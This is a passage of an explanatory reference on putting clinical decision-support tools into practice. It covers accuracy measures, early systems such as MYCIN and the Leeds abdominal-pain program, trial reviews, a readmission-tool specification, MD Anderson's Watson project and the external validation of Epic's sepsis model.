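# Putting AI decision-support tools into clinical practice: limits set by data, clinicians' time, regulation and usability

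## What decision-support tools do, and why accurate ones have gone unused

A clinical decision-support tool is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient, or estimates that patient's risk, while the clinician makes the decision. Hospitals and clinics use these tools to warn about drug interactions, point out overdue tests, identify patients who are likely to get worse and suggest diagnoses. By the 1970s researchers had programs that matched or beat specialists in tests, yet few doctors adopted them. Bad advice was seldom the main obstacle, and much of what prevented adoption then still hinders tools that use machine learning or large language models.

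### One patient, from data to action

Suppose a man of 70 comes to an emergency department with a fever. A nurse takes his temperature, pulse and blood pressure and types them into the electronic health record, the software clinicians use to read and write patients' notes, results and orders. An hour later the laboratory adds his blood results. The decision-support tool uses these entries to compute an output, such as a 12% probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The output might appear as a number beside his name on a list, as a message on a nurse's phone, or as an interruptive alert, which a clinician must answer before continuing work. The clinician then acts on the output, perhaps by ordering antibiotics, or overrides the alert, which means dismissing it without following its advice.

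The calculation is one step in this process. If the blood result comes late, or the message goes to a doctor who has just left, the tool does not help the man.

The calculation can use fixed rules, a risk score learned from data, or a language model. In the simplest tools, experts write the rules, such as raising an alert if the temperature is above one value and the pulse above another. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2024) notes that most decision-support tools have historically been of this sort. A clinician can read a rule and see why it fired, but rules capture little of the knowledge that experienced doctors can't put into words. For a risk score learned from data, an algorithm uses the records of past patients to work out how much weight to give each measurement. The score can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, along with any errors and biases in the care those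 patients received, and how it reaches a result is often hard to inspect. A language model can read the notes themselves, including sentences like "wife says he has been muddled since Tuesday", and reply in prose, as a tool in Kenyan primary-care clinics does.

### What "accurate" means

Somebody has to choose the threshold, the risk score above which the tool raises an alert. The table shows what might happen to 1,000 invented patients, 50 of whom have the condition.

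| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, in this case 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The clinician sees only the flagged patients, in the top row, so the figure that matters in practice is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It is only 40 of 135, or 30%, even though the sensitivity and specificity both look good.

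Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same tool were used with the same sensitivity and specificity on a ward where 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition, it would raise 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so only 7% would be correct. Positive predictive value also depends on the alert threshold. A lower threshold might catch 45 of the original 50 patients but also raise 285 false alerts, reducing the positive predictive value to 14%.

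Papers about new models usually lead with another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the tool scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The patients in the table form 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the tool ranks 42,750 of them correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing models because it covers every possible threshold, but it doesn't show how many alerts a nurse will get in a shift or how many of them will be worth acting on.

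### The abdominal-pain program

The best-documented early case of an accurate program that worked less well elsewhere comes from Leeds, where the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. They chose this problem partly because it suited measurement. A handful of conditions account for nearly all cases, doctors diagnose mostly from symptoms and examination, and an operation usually shows which diagnosis was right. The program used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new findings, to divide the probability among seven possible diagnoses.

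In 1971 the team ran the program on 304 patients at Leeds General Infirmary and kept its output from the surgeons to avoid influencing them. The program's leading diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%, often after examining the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program's accuracy followed a good deal of preparation. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a 1999 commentary by Hasman, describes how the team checked whether different doctors recorded each symptom in the same way and dropped the items on which they differed. The team also took the program's probabilities from real patients, having found that it did markedly worse with clinicians' estimates.

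Other hospitals then tried the program. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, reported on eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The program's leading diagnosis matched the final one in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it, well below the earlier 91.8%. The figure would have passed 70% if doctors had not skipped the obvious cases. The doctors' own diagnoses still improved. The first doctor to see the patient was right 45.6% of the time before the program arrived and 65.3% afterwards, and the share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

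In four of the centres, Adams and colleagues divided the doctors into groups. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% among doctors who received only a structured form, which prompted them to record the relevant findings, and reached 64.8% among those who had both the form and the computer. More than half of the gain therefore came with the form alone. Sutton's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), a review of the field, advised researchers to leave the computer aside and concentrate on structured forms and feedback to doctors. Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), a separate test on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, found that the program was right in 48–59% of cases and the clinicians in 65%.

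Several things were different outside Leeds. In the original trial, registrars (doctors some years into surgical training) collected the findings, whereas the doctors who examined patients in the eight-centre study were more junior. Hasman adds that doctors elsewhere understood some of the terms differently, so the same tick on the form no longer meant the same thing, and that family doctors sent different kinds of patients to different hospitals.

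The probability of a diagnosis depends partly on which patients are referred to the hospital. For example, a set of findings might be four times as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain, which has no apparent cause. Among the Leeds patients, 28% had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain. If those are the only two possible diagnoses, the odds of appendicitis are 4 × 28 to 49, a probability of 70%. At a hypothetical hospital that receives milder cases, where 10% have appendicitis and 70% have non-specific pain, the odds are 4 × 10 to 70 and the true probability is 36%, but a program still using the Leeds figures would give 70%.

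Even where the advice was useful, getting it took too long. The desktop version needed about five minutes per patient, which Hasman thought far too much for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. At that rate, the program would take 75 to 100 minutes a day. In the eight-centre study, doctors ran the computer themselves in 44.5% of the cases where the trial encouraged its use, and a research assistant ran it in another 29.6%. Centres that paid for an assistant spent an average of £3,000 a year on the salary, compared with a one-off £2,500 for the hardware.

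That help was not always available outside research projects. Seven health districts in north-west England began a trial of the program in 1987, and only two still used it routinely after twelve months. Drawing on interviews with the people involved, *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) attributes the failures to a lack of support from senior doctors, junior doctors' dislike of the program, and too little clerical support.

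### MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for serious infections. It applied rules that they had drawn from specialists, but it was never used on a hospital ward.

In MYCIN's best-known test, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each. One was MYCIN's, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the rest came from five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that some came from a computer. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. Ten cases is a small number, and the experts disagreed a good deal, but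 the result gives no reason to think that poor advice kept MYCIN out of use.

The test left out the work of entering patient data, because MYCIN was given clinical summaries that somebody had already prepared. On a ward, the doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. With pauses when the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, gives this as a main reason why they never tried it in routine care. They considered linking MYCIN to the laboratory computers but dropped the idea because they lacked the resources and because a shared research machine could not have offered doctors a reliable service anyway.

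They also doubted that anyone would use the program. Data on antibiotic use showed a need for better prescribing, but individual doctors seemed content with their own choices, and a doctor who feels sure has no reason to consult a program. Hasman describes a later study in an emergency department in which junior doctors were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses but right in fewer than 60% of cases.

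And the knowledge went stale. Development stopped in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections.

The same group began work on their next program, ONCOCIN, by studying how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic. Doctors there already filled in a paper sheet for every patient on an experimental chemotherapy plan. ONCOCIN put that sheet on a screen and worked out a treatment recommendation while the doctor entered the data. Data entry took five to seven minutes, about as long as the abdominal-pain program needed, but it replaced work the doctor would otherwise have done by hand. The clinic began limited use of ONCOCIN in May 1981.

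### What the trials found

By the early 2000s there were enough randomised trials of decision-support systems to study what the ones that changed practice had in common. In *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005) reviewed 70 trials with about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients. They recorded whether each system had significantly improved practice and which of 15 expert-recommended features it had, then used regression to find which features predicted success.

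Of the 70 systems, 68% improved practice. Four features independently predicted success: supplying advice automatically as part of clinicians' workflow (the order in which staff do their tasks, and who does each), supplying it at the time and place of the decision, recommending an action rather than just giving an assessment, and using a computer, which some of the older systems did not. Of the 32 systems with all four, 30 succeeded. The difference was greatest for automatic delivery, whose importance MYCIN's developers had guessed. Of the systems that supplied advice unasked, 75% improved practice, while none of those that left clinicians to seek it out did.

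*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013), a later and larger analysis of 162 trials, found, however, that neither automatic delivery nor delivery at the time of care predicted success. Systems that showed their advice inside the electronic record or the ordering software had about a third the odds of success of other systems. Roshanov and colleagues suspect alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after seeing many useless ones. A prompt may work well on its own but less well alongside a dozen others. Lobach, who co-wrote the 2005 review, asked in a 2013 editorial, *The road to effective clinical decision support*, whether the field now understood what makes decision support effective, and answered "no".

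Both analyses compare different systems in different hospitals, so neither can prove that a given feature caused success. In the later analysis, systems evaluated by their own developers had about four times the odds of success of those evaluated by others. Success usually meant a change in what clinicians did. In the reviews from which Roshanov and colleagues drew their data, 52–64% of trials found an improvement in the process of care, while only 15–31% of those that measured patients' health found a benefit.

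Automatic, well-timed advice probably removes one obstacle to use but leaves others. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, looked at how often clinicians used a system when they had the chance. In 52 of their 55 studies, the advice came when and where it was needed, yet average use was only 34.2% and varied enormously between studies. Use was higher where the team had formally checked beforehand that the patient data existed and were good enough, and where it had addressed other barriers to the change it wanted, such as the cost of a drug. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible trials reported use, so when a trial found no benefit, readers often cannot tell whether the advice was poor or clinicians ignored it.

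Practitioners have summarized much of this experience as the "five rights" of decision support: the right information, to the right person, in the right format, through the right channel, at the right point in the workflow.

### Four limits

The failures of older decision-support tools are a fair guide to new ones, up to a point. Peek and colleagues cite a review of 111 studies which found that most of the factors that help or hinder rule-based tools also apply to machine-learning tools. The exceptions were intellectual property, regulation and social attitudes. Limits set by data, clinicians' time, regulation and usability can each keep a model out of use even when its predictions are good.

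The first limit is data. A hospital may not take a measurement that a model needs, may get it only after the decision, or may define it differently, as happened with the abdominal-pain program. A model may also rely on entries that clinicians make only once they already suspect the condition. Researchers have examined this weakness in the sepsis model from Epic, an American vendor of medical record systems.

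Clinicians' time would have limited the use of MYCIN. Typing and answering alerts both take time, and most alerts may be false even when a tool's sensitivity and specificity seem good.

The law can keep a tool out of the clinic altogether. If software counts as a medical device, meaning a regulated product with a medical purpose, its maker must meet the regulator's requirements before selling it for that use. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from sending patients' notes to the company that runs the model, and uncertainty about who is liable for a wrong recommendation may be enough to deter a hospital's board if it is cautious.

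A tool is usable if a busy clinician can find its advice, understand it and act on it. Clinicians can't use a correct probability on a screen they never open, and a warning doesn't help them if it doesn't suggest what to do next.

Little has been published on how often each limit has proved decisive. Bogner, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, screened 10,875 records and read 494 papers in full. Thirteen described the introduction of an AI decision-support tool into real care in enough detail to include, and nine of those stated what had helped or hindered it. From these nine, the team extracted 16 barriers and 12 helpful factors. Common barriers included poor fit with workflow, weak or scattered data, models that clinicians could not interpret, and a lack of skill or motivation among users.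 Helpful factors included early study of users' needs and the support of respected colleagues.

The search ended in May 2022, before language-model tools reached clinics, and five of the thirteen systems involved no machine learning. None of the 28 factors concerned policy, law or cost, but this is weak evidence that any of these is unimportant. Bogner and colleagues suggest that projects that reached a ward had probably already passed a cost-benefit analysis, and they warn that their sample may under-represent abandoned attempts. Similarly, a tool that a hospital's lawyers stopped before launch could not have appeared among the thirteen.

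## Choosing a decision that someone is able to act on

Before a hospital looks at any software, it should write one page describing the decision it wants to improve, who makes that decision, the action the tool's output should trigger, and the staff and equipment that action requires. Writing this page can show, before anyone buys or tests a model, that a tool has no prospect of helping patients.

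Hospitals have often started with the tool rather than the need. Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, said in *AI regrets?*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, that Reid had pursued interesting ideas before it "had fully defined the problem". Reid now starts with the need and the outcome it wants. Siddiqui says this has made it slower to start projects but faster to get results from them.

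### A specification for a readmission tool

Suppose a hospital discharges 200 patients a week from its medical wards, and about 40 return within 30 days. Its managers want a tool that predicts which patients will return. They might begin with a page like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which patients get extra follow-up in their first week at home |
| Who decides | The discharge nurse on duty, or a named deputy |
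| What happens now | The nurse chooses from memory and phones about 10 patients a week |
| Output | A list of the patients at highest risk, about 30 a week, by 10 a.m. on the day before discharge |
| Action | A pharmacist checks the patient's medicines before discharge; the nurse phones within two days and books a clinic visit if something is wrong |
| Staff and equipment | 15 hours of nurse time and 10 hours of pharmacist time a week; eight reserved clinic appointments; a telephone interpreter |
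| When to ignore the list | The patient is going to a hospice or nursing home that provides its own follow-up |
| Owner | The head of nursing for the medical wards, who has the authority to move staff |
| Measures | Share of listed patients phoned within two days; readmissions within 30 days |
| Reason to stop | After three months, nurses are phoning fewer than half of the listed patients |

Suppose the hospital skips the page and installs only the score. A doctor opens the record of a woman with heart failure and sees "readmission risk 41%" in red. She is well enough to leave, and somebody in the emergency department is waiting for her bed. The doctor can't keep her in hospital just because of a percentage, has no clinic appointment to offer, and already knew that she was frail. The prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't change her care. She goes home and comes back nine days later.

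Suppose 12 of the 30 patients on the weekly list would be readmitted without extra help. If staff reach 80% of them, and follow-up calls prevent a quarter of readmissions among those reached, the tool prevents 12 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 2.4 readmissions a week. A better model that put 15 such patients on the list would raise the figure to 3, as would keeping the original model and reaching everyone on its list. If nobody makes the calls, neither model prevents any readmissions.

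Once the action is written down, the team can also ask which patients it helps most, and these may not be the patients at highest risk. Suppose ten patients with advanced disease each have a 60% chance of readmission, and a phone call prevents one in 20 of their readmissions. Calling all ten prevents 0.3 readmissions. Another ten patients each have a 30% chance, mostly because they are confused about new tablets, and a call prevents one in three of their readmissions. Calling all ten of them prevents one readmission. A list ranked by risk would put the first group at the top. A team that noticed this might predict problems with medicines instead, or offer the first group something other than a phone call.

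The row for the owner is easy to leave out. Ryan Smith, chief digital and information officer of Intermountain Health in Utah, told Becker's Hospital Review that operational ownership had mattered more than technical sophistication in Intermountain's AI projects. In the invented hospital, a data scientist could own the model but could not free a nurse for 15 hours a week.

### Outputs that lead to a single action

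The most direct evidence for starting with the action comes from a review of 275 publications on AI in diagnosis, prediction, decision support and health economics. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, concluded that in the studies that showed real clinical benefit, the output led straight to a specific action that a clinician could carry out, with little left to decide.

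One example is the Hypotension Prediction trial, in which anaesthetists received warnings from a model when a patient's blood pressure was about to fall during surgery. An anaesthetist is already beside the patient, with drugs and fluids to hand, and can treat at once. Another example is software that looks for polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, during a colonoscopy. It marks a suspicious patch on the video while the doctor is watching and the camera is still in place.

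Sepsis tools have had more variable results. Staff have to interpret the alert and pass it up through the team, and several people may have to change what they do. When a man arrives in the emergency department with a fever, for example, a nurse might read the alert and call a doctor, who examines him and orders antibiotics for another nurse to give. If each of these five steps happens promptly 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five happen promptly only 59% of the time.

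This explanation is plausible, but Xu and colleagues reached it by comparing studies after the fact and did not test it. Some of the contrast between the three uses may instead reflect what the trials measured. A colonoscopy trial can count the growths that doctors find that day, whereas a sepsis trial may have to show fewer deaths, which is much harder.

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of 54 randomised trials, found a similar pattern. It reported consistent gains in diagnostic accuracy from 17 trials of tools that interpret images and other signals. Results were mixed in 15 trials of prediction and decision-support tools, where the benefit depended on how well the tool fitted into the workflow.

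Better evidence would require researchers to record what clinicians did with the output, but they rarely do. Of the 275 publications Xu and colleagues reviewed, only 13 (4.7%) reported a workflow measure, such as how often clinicians accepted alerts or how long they took to act. Another 249 described a real-world setting but reported no workflow measure. Xu and colleagues worked mostly from titles and abstracts, so they will have missed measures that appear only in the full text, and 169 of the publications were reviews. The true share is probably higher, but Kouri and colleagues found a similar shortage of data on use.

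Xu and colleagues note that a tool fully connected to the electronic health record can still fail if nobody is clearly responsible for responding to its output, if the output comes too late, or if no feasible action follows from it.

### Prompting conversations about serious illness

Cancer doctors at the University of Pennsylvania's health system took part in a trial where it was clear what the decision was, who would make it and what action would follow. Many people with cancer die without a recorded conversation about what matters to them and what care they would want near the end of life. Clinicians know they should have these conversations but tend to put them off, and it can be hard to judge when a patient is nearing death.

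Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, used a model to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. They used the estimates to prompt oncology clinicians to have serious illness conversations, rather than only displaying the estimates in the record. Every week, clinicians received an email that listed their high-risk patients with upcoming appointments and compared how often they held these conversations with how often their colleagues did. Unless they had opted out, they also got a text message before seeing such a patient. The text therefore reached the clinician who could have the conversation, before an appointment that was already scheduled.

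In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed nine clinics and 20,506 patients over 40 weeks. The clinics began using the machine-learning prompts at different times, in random order, which let the team compare visits with and without them. Among high-risk patients, the share of visits with a recorded serious illness conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%.

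That is a fourfold rise. Most visits still had no recorded conversation, but patients don't need one at every appointment. There was also some sign that care changed. Of the patients who died, 7.5% in the prompted group received chemotherapy or other drug treatment for their cancer close to death, compared with 10.4% in the other group. The prompts had no detectable effect on hospice enrolment, intensive care or deaths in hospital.

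Clinicians received the comparison with colleagues, the lists and the texts as a package, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model. A simpler way of choosing patients might have worked nearly as well with the same reminders. A later trial with 4,450 patients, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, combined prompts to clinicians with prompts to patients. It found only a marginal improvement over an active control group, which also received some intervention. The ratio of hazard ratios was 1.55, where 1 would mean the two groups fared the same. The effect in the first trial may have been large partly because so little was happening before it.

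### IBM Watson at MD Anderson

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62.1 million on the Oncology Expert Advisor, which used IBM's Watson system to advise cancer doctors, but never put it into routine use. People often confuse it with Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

Watson was meant to analyse the records of patients with leukaemia and lung cancer. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), clinicians would then use the results to offer advice on care and match patients with clinical trials. To match patients with trials, a research nurse might check a list of candidates and contact those who qualify, whereas advice on care covers dozens of decisions, from the first choice of drug to when to stop treatment. MD Anderson's own doctors were already among the leading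 experts on many of those decisions.

The project also moved from leukaemia to lung cancer, which has different drugs, trials and specialists. Meanwhile, the hospital replaced its electronic health record with one from Epic. The project team had not connected the advisor to the new system, so even doctors who wanted its advice could not have received it as part of their ordinary work.

A University of Texas audit made the project's problems public in February 2017. It found that MD Anderson had skirted the university system's purchasing rules (*Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures*, The Cancer Letter, 2017). Chin, the scientist in charge, had arranged contracts with IBM and the consultancy PwC, most of them without competitive bidding, according to an article carried by MacSurfer. PwC was to write a business plan for any cancer products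 that came out of the work. The auditors also found that the project had bypassed the hospital's normal approval process for information technology, and that the hospital had paid invoices in full regardless of what the contractors delivered.

IBM called the research project a success and said MD Anderson could probably have deployed the tool if it had chosen to. The hospital said it had put the project on hold and would invite competing bids to see how far the industry had progressed. The audit can't settle that disagreement, because the auditors examined purchasing and gave no opinion on whether the software worked.

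Suchi Saria, a machine-learning researcher whose company sells AI to hospitals, gave MedCity News (2023) another explanation for the failure of IBM's partnerships with MD Anderson and Memorial Sloan Kettering. In Saria's view, IBM had impressive technology but very little experience of health care, and the two sides were too far apart.

The lack of a clear decision was probably not the only reason the project failed, since weak control of spending and a change of record system can also cause a well-chosen project to fail. But a narrower aim, such as finding leukaemia patients eligible for trials, would have given the hospital something to test long before it spent $62.1 million.

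### What hospitals are turning down

Hospital executives have become more willing to talk about the AI they don't want. In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, Bruce (2026) reported in October that technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere still rule out certain uses. A month later, in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, Bruce (2026) described tools that health systems were dropping, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health in Florida and AI cameras at Renown meant to deal with falls. Patients had ignored some of the dropped tools, and Epic had made others redundant.

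A specification would have helped with both problems. If a tool relies on patients to act, the specification has to name the patient as the person who acts, and someone can then ask a few patients whether they would use the tool. Filling in the row for what happens now would also prompt someone to check whether the record system already does the job or soon will.

*Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold* (Dyrda, 2026) reported in September that chief medical and nursing officers at major American health systems thought investment was outpacing strategic discipline. Aaron Miri, Baptist Health's digital chief, has proposed that new projects go ahead only if they have a defined return, either time given back to clinicians or a direct financial gain. He also told Becker's Hospital Review that Baptist had been too cautious where it had clear uses for AI.

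Many hospitals are also reluctant to let AI work without a person checking it. In a survey described in *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review), 62.5% of health-system leaders named misinterpretation of data as the main risk of using AI without human oversight, and 75% said they relied on people to validate AI output. This evidence is thin because the company that released the survey, Carta Healthcare, sells to hospitals, and the reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so there may have been as few as eight respondents.

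If a person is to stay in charge, the specification should also include the time needed to check each output. A hospital that requires human review without saying who will do it makes the same mistake as one that installs a readmission score without hiring a nurse to act on it.

### Assistants tied to no single decision

A one-page specification like the one above doesn't suit a general-purpose assistant, such as a secure version of ChatGPT. In one morning, a doctor might use it to summarise a long record, check a drug interaction and draft a letter to a family, and writing a specification for every question would be impractical. Some hospitals still consider these assistants among their most useful AI tools. In MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*, Rebecca Mishuris, the health system's chief health information officer, counted productivity tools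 and secure access to large language models among its most useful applications.

One argument for tools that answer clinicians' questions is that the clinician chooses which decision the tool supports, so no manager has to guess the questions in advance when specifying it. A doctor who asks whether two drugs are safe together is already making a decision and can act on the answer.

Cost also matters when choosing which decision to support. Boston Children's Hospital hurried into contracts with specialist AI companies before checking whether general platforms could do the same work. John Brownstein, its chief innovation officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that the hospital now asks whether it would be "paying a premium for something a foundation model already handles well". A foundation model is a large general model that people can adapt to many tasks. A hospital that buys a separate tool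 for each decision also has to connect, maintain and monitor each one.

Staff may use general models whether or not the hospital provides one. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association (AMA) survey in which 81% of physicians had adopted AI. Louis Jeansonne, chief medical information officer at Ochsner Health, told the AMA that people will use an effective solution if the hospital supplies one. Providing an approved assistant may therefore keep staff from entering patients' details into unapproved ones.

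The technology may also be changing too fast for a detailed plan. Rohit Chandra, Cleveland Clinic's digital chief, called today's tools "probably the most immature version that we're going to see" and argued that hospitals need room to experiment and let some projects fail (Kayser, 2026, in *AI Chief*).

These are good reasons to offer clinicians an assistant, but weaker reasons to expect patients to do better. The 81% figure covers many kinds of AI, including software that writes up consultations, and measures use rather than benefit. An assistant also responds only when a clinician asks it a question. The same was true of the unsuccessful on-request systems in Kawamoto and colleagues' review, although those were far more awkward to use than a modern chatbot.

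The trial evidence on conversational AI is encouraging, but it mostly concerns tools for patients rather than decision support for clinicians. Ceccarelli and colleagues found the most consistent benefits in 22 trials of conversational and adaptive tools, particularly those that helped patients manage a chronic disease, change their habits or keep up with treatment. A program that coaches people with diabetes has a definite user and purpose, and would easily fit on the one-page specification.

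A hospital can reasonably provide a general assistant for everyday work, judge it on time saved and errors reported, and also write a specification for any use where it expects a clinical benefit or where a wrong answer could do serious harm. Summarising a record before a routine visit might not need its own specification. If the hospital wants doctors to rely on the assistant for chemotherapy doses, it needs to say who checks the dose, what they check it against, and before which step in giving the drug.

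## Checking that the data exist when the decision is made

Once a hospital has settled which decision a tool should support and when clinicians make it, someone has to check that the tool's inputs are in the electronic health record by then. Developers usually build and test models on completed records, including any results that arrived after the decision. In practice, the tool has only what staff and laboratories have entered by the time the clinician decides.

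### Listing the inputs

The team starts with a list of every input the model uses. For each one, the team needs to know when staff enter it, when it reaches the model, how often it is still missing when the clinician decides, and whether it exists only because a clinician already suspects the diagnosis. The vendor can supply the list, but the team has to get the times from the hospital's own records of recent patients. The table gives part of the list for a sepsis tool in an invented emergency department, where doctors usually decide on treatment about an hour after a patient arrives.

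| Input | When staff enter it | When the model can read it | Missing after one hour | Reveals suspicion of sepsis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, past diagnoses | At registration | Next scoring run | 2% | No |
| Temperature, pulse, blood pressure | 5 to 30 minutes after measuring them | Next scoring run | 8% | A little: nurses recheck patients who worry them |
| Blood count | When the laboratory releases it | About 50 minutes after the blood draw | 35% | A little: most sick patients get one |
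| Lactate, which rises when organs lack oxygen | When the laboratory releases it | About 40 minutes after the blood draw | 60% | Mostly |
| Order for a blood culture, which tests for bacteria | When the doctor signs it | Next scoring run | 70% | Yes |
| Order for antibiotics | When the doctor signs it | Next scoring run | 75% | Yes |

A record can hold several timestamps for the same blood count: when the nurse drew the blood, when the laboratory finished the test and when the result appeared on screen. If the team uses the time of the draw, its evaluation will let the tool use a result that nobody had until 50 minutes later. The safest method is to rebuild each patient's record as it stood at the moment of decision and run the model on that.

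The team should also count how many values are missing when the decision is made. Even if 98% of patients have a blood count at some point in their hospital stay, a third might not have one yet when the doctor has to choose. Whether a result exists can also be informative, whatever its value. If doctors order lactate mainly for patients who worry them, a model can learn to associate having a lactate result with higher risk, even when the result is normal.

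Some inputs show that a clinician already suspects an infection, and whether that is a problem depends on the decision the tool supports. An antibiotic order doesn't help a tool find patients whose infection nobody has suspected yet, but it is useful to a tool that looks for patients who had a blood culture two hours ago and still have no antibiotics.

The team also has to find out when scoring starts. At a hospital that Aquino described in CAP Today, Epic's sepsis tool begins scanning the record once the patient is in a room, so a patient who waits two hours for a room has no score during that time.

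Tools that read notes need the same check. Clinicians may write the note after the patient has left, as happened in Kenyan primary-care clinics. A note may also contain the suspicion that the tool should anticipate. A model that picks up "?sepsis" from a doctor's note will look accurate, but it only repeats what that doctor already suspects.

### One patient, hour by hour

The example of the 70-year-old man with a fever, from the start of this reference, shows how a tool can appear to give early warning when it doesn't. Suppose the tool scores him every 15 minutes and raises an alert when his score is 6 or higher.

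| Time | What happens | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | He registers; the record already holds his age and past diagnoses | None |
| 13:20 | A nurse finds a temperature of 38.6°C and a pulse of 112, and types them in at 13:35 | None |
| 13:45 | The model runs with these readings | 3 |
| 13:50 | A doctor examines him, suspects sepsis and orders a blood count, lactate and blood cultures | 3 |
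| 14:00 | The model runs with the new orders | 4 |
| 14:10 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 4 |
| 14:15 | The model runs with the antibiotic order, and the alert appears | 7 |
| 14:40 | The laboratory releases the blood count and lactate | 7 |
| 15:00 | His blood pressure has fallen and a kidney test is abnormal; with these signs of organ failure, he now meets the formal criteria for sepsis | 9 |

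The alert came 25 minutes after the doctor suspected sepsis and five minutes after the doctor ordered the treatment it was meant to prompt. An evaluator who measures lead time to the point when the patient met the formal criteria will still credit the tool with 45 minutes of warning.

This order of events is usual. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 3,766 hospital stays with sepsis at the University of Michigan. In 84.8% of them, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The median order preceded the criteria by 55 minutes for antibiotics, 46 minutes for blood cultures and 43 minutes for lactate tests.

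### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. A penalty during training keeps the weights small. The inputs included vital signs, laboratory results and antibiotics, the last of which is unusual for a tool meant to prompt treatment. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

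In 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Karandeep Singh published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The alerts were correct in 843 hospitalisations, a positive predictive value of 12%.

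Of those 843 patients, 660 didn't need the alert either, because clinicians had treated them promptly. The other 183 did not get antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose treatment was late.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital does before using the model, and had chosen a low threshold. A low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

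The argument about the threshold is weak. Michigan's hospital used a threshold of six, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have cut the false alerts but missed more than the 67% of cases missed at six, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic had a better point about the 183 patients, some of whom might have benefited from earlier treatment. Whether that was worth 6,971 alerts depends on how much time the staff had to spare.

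### When does sepsis begin?

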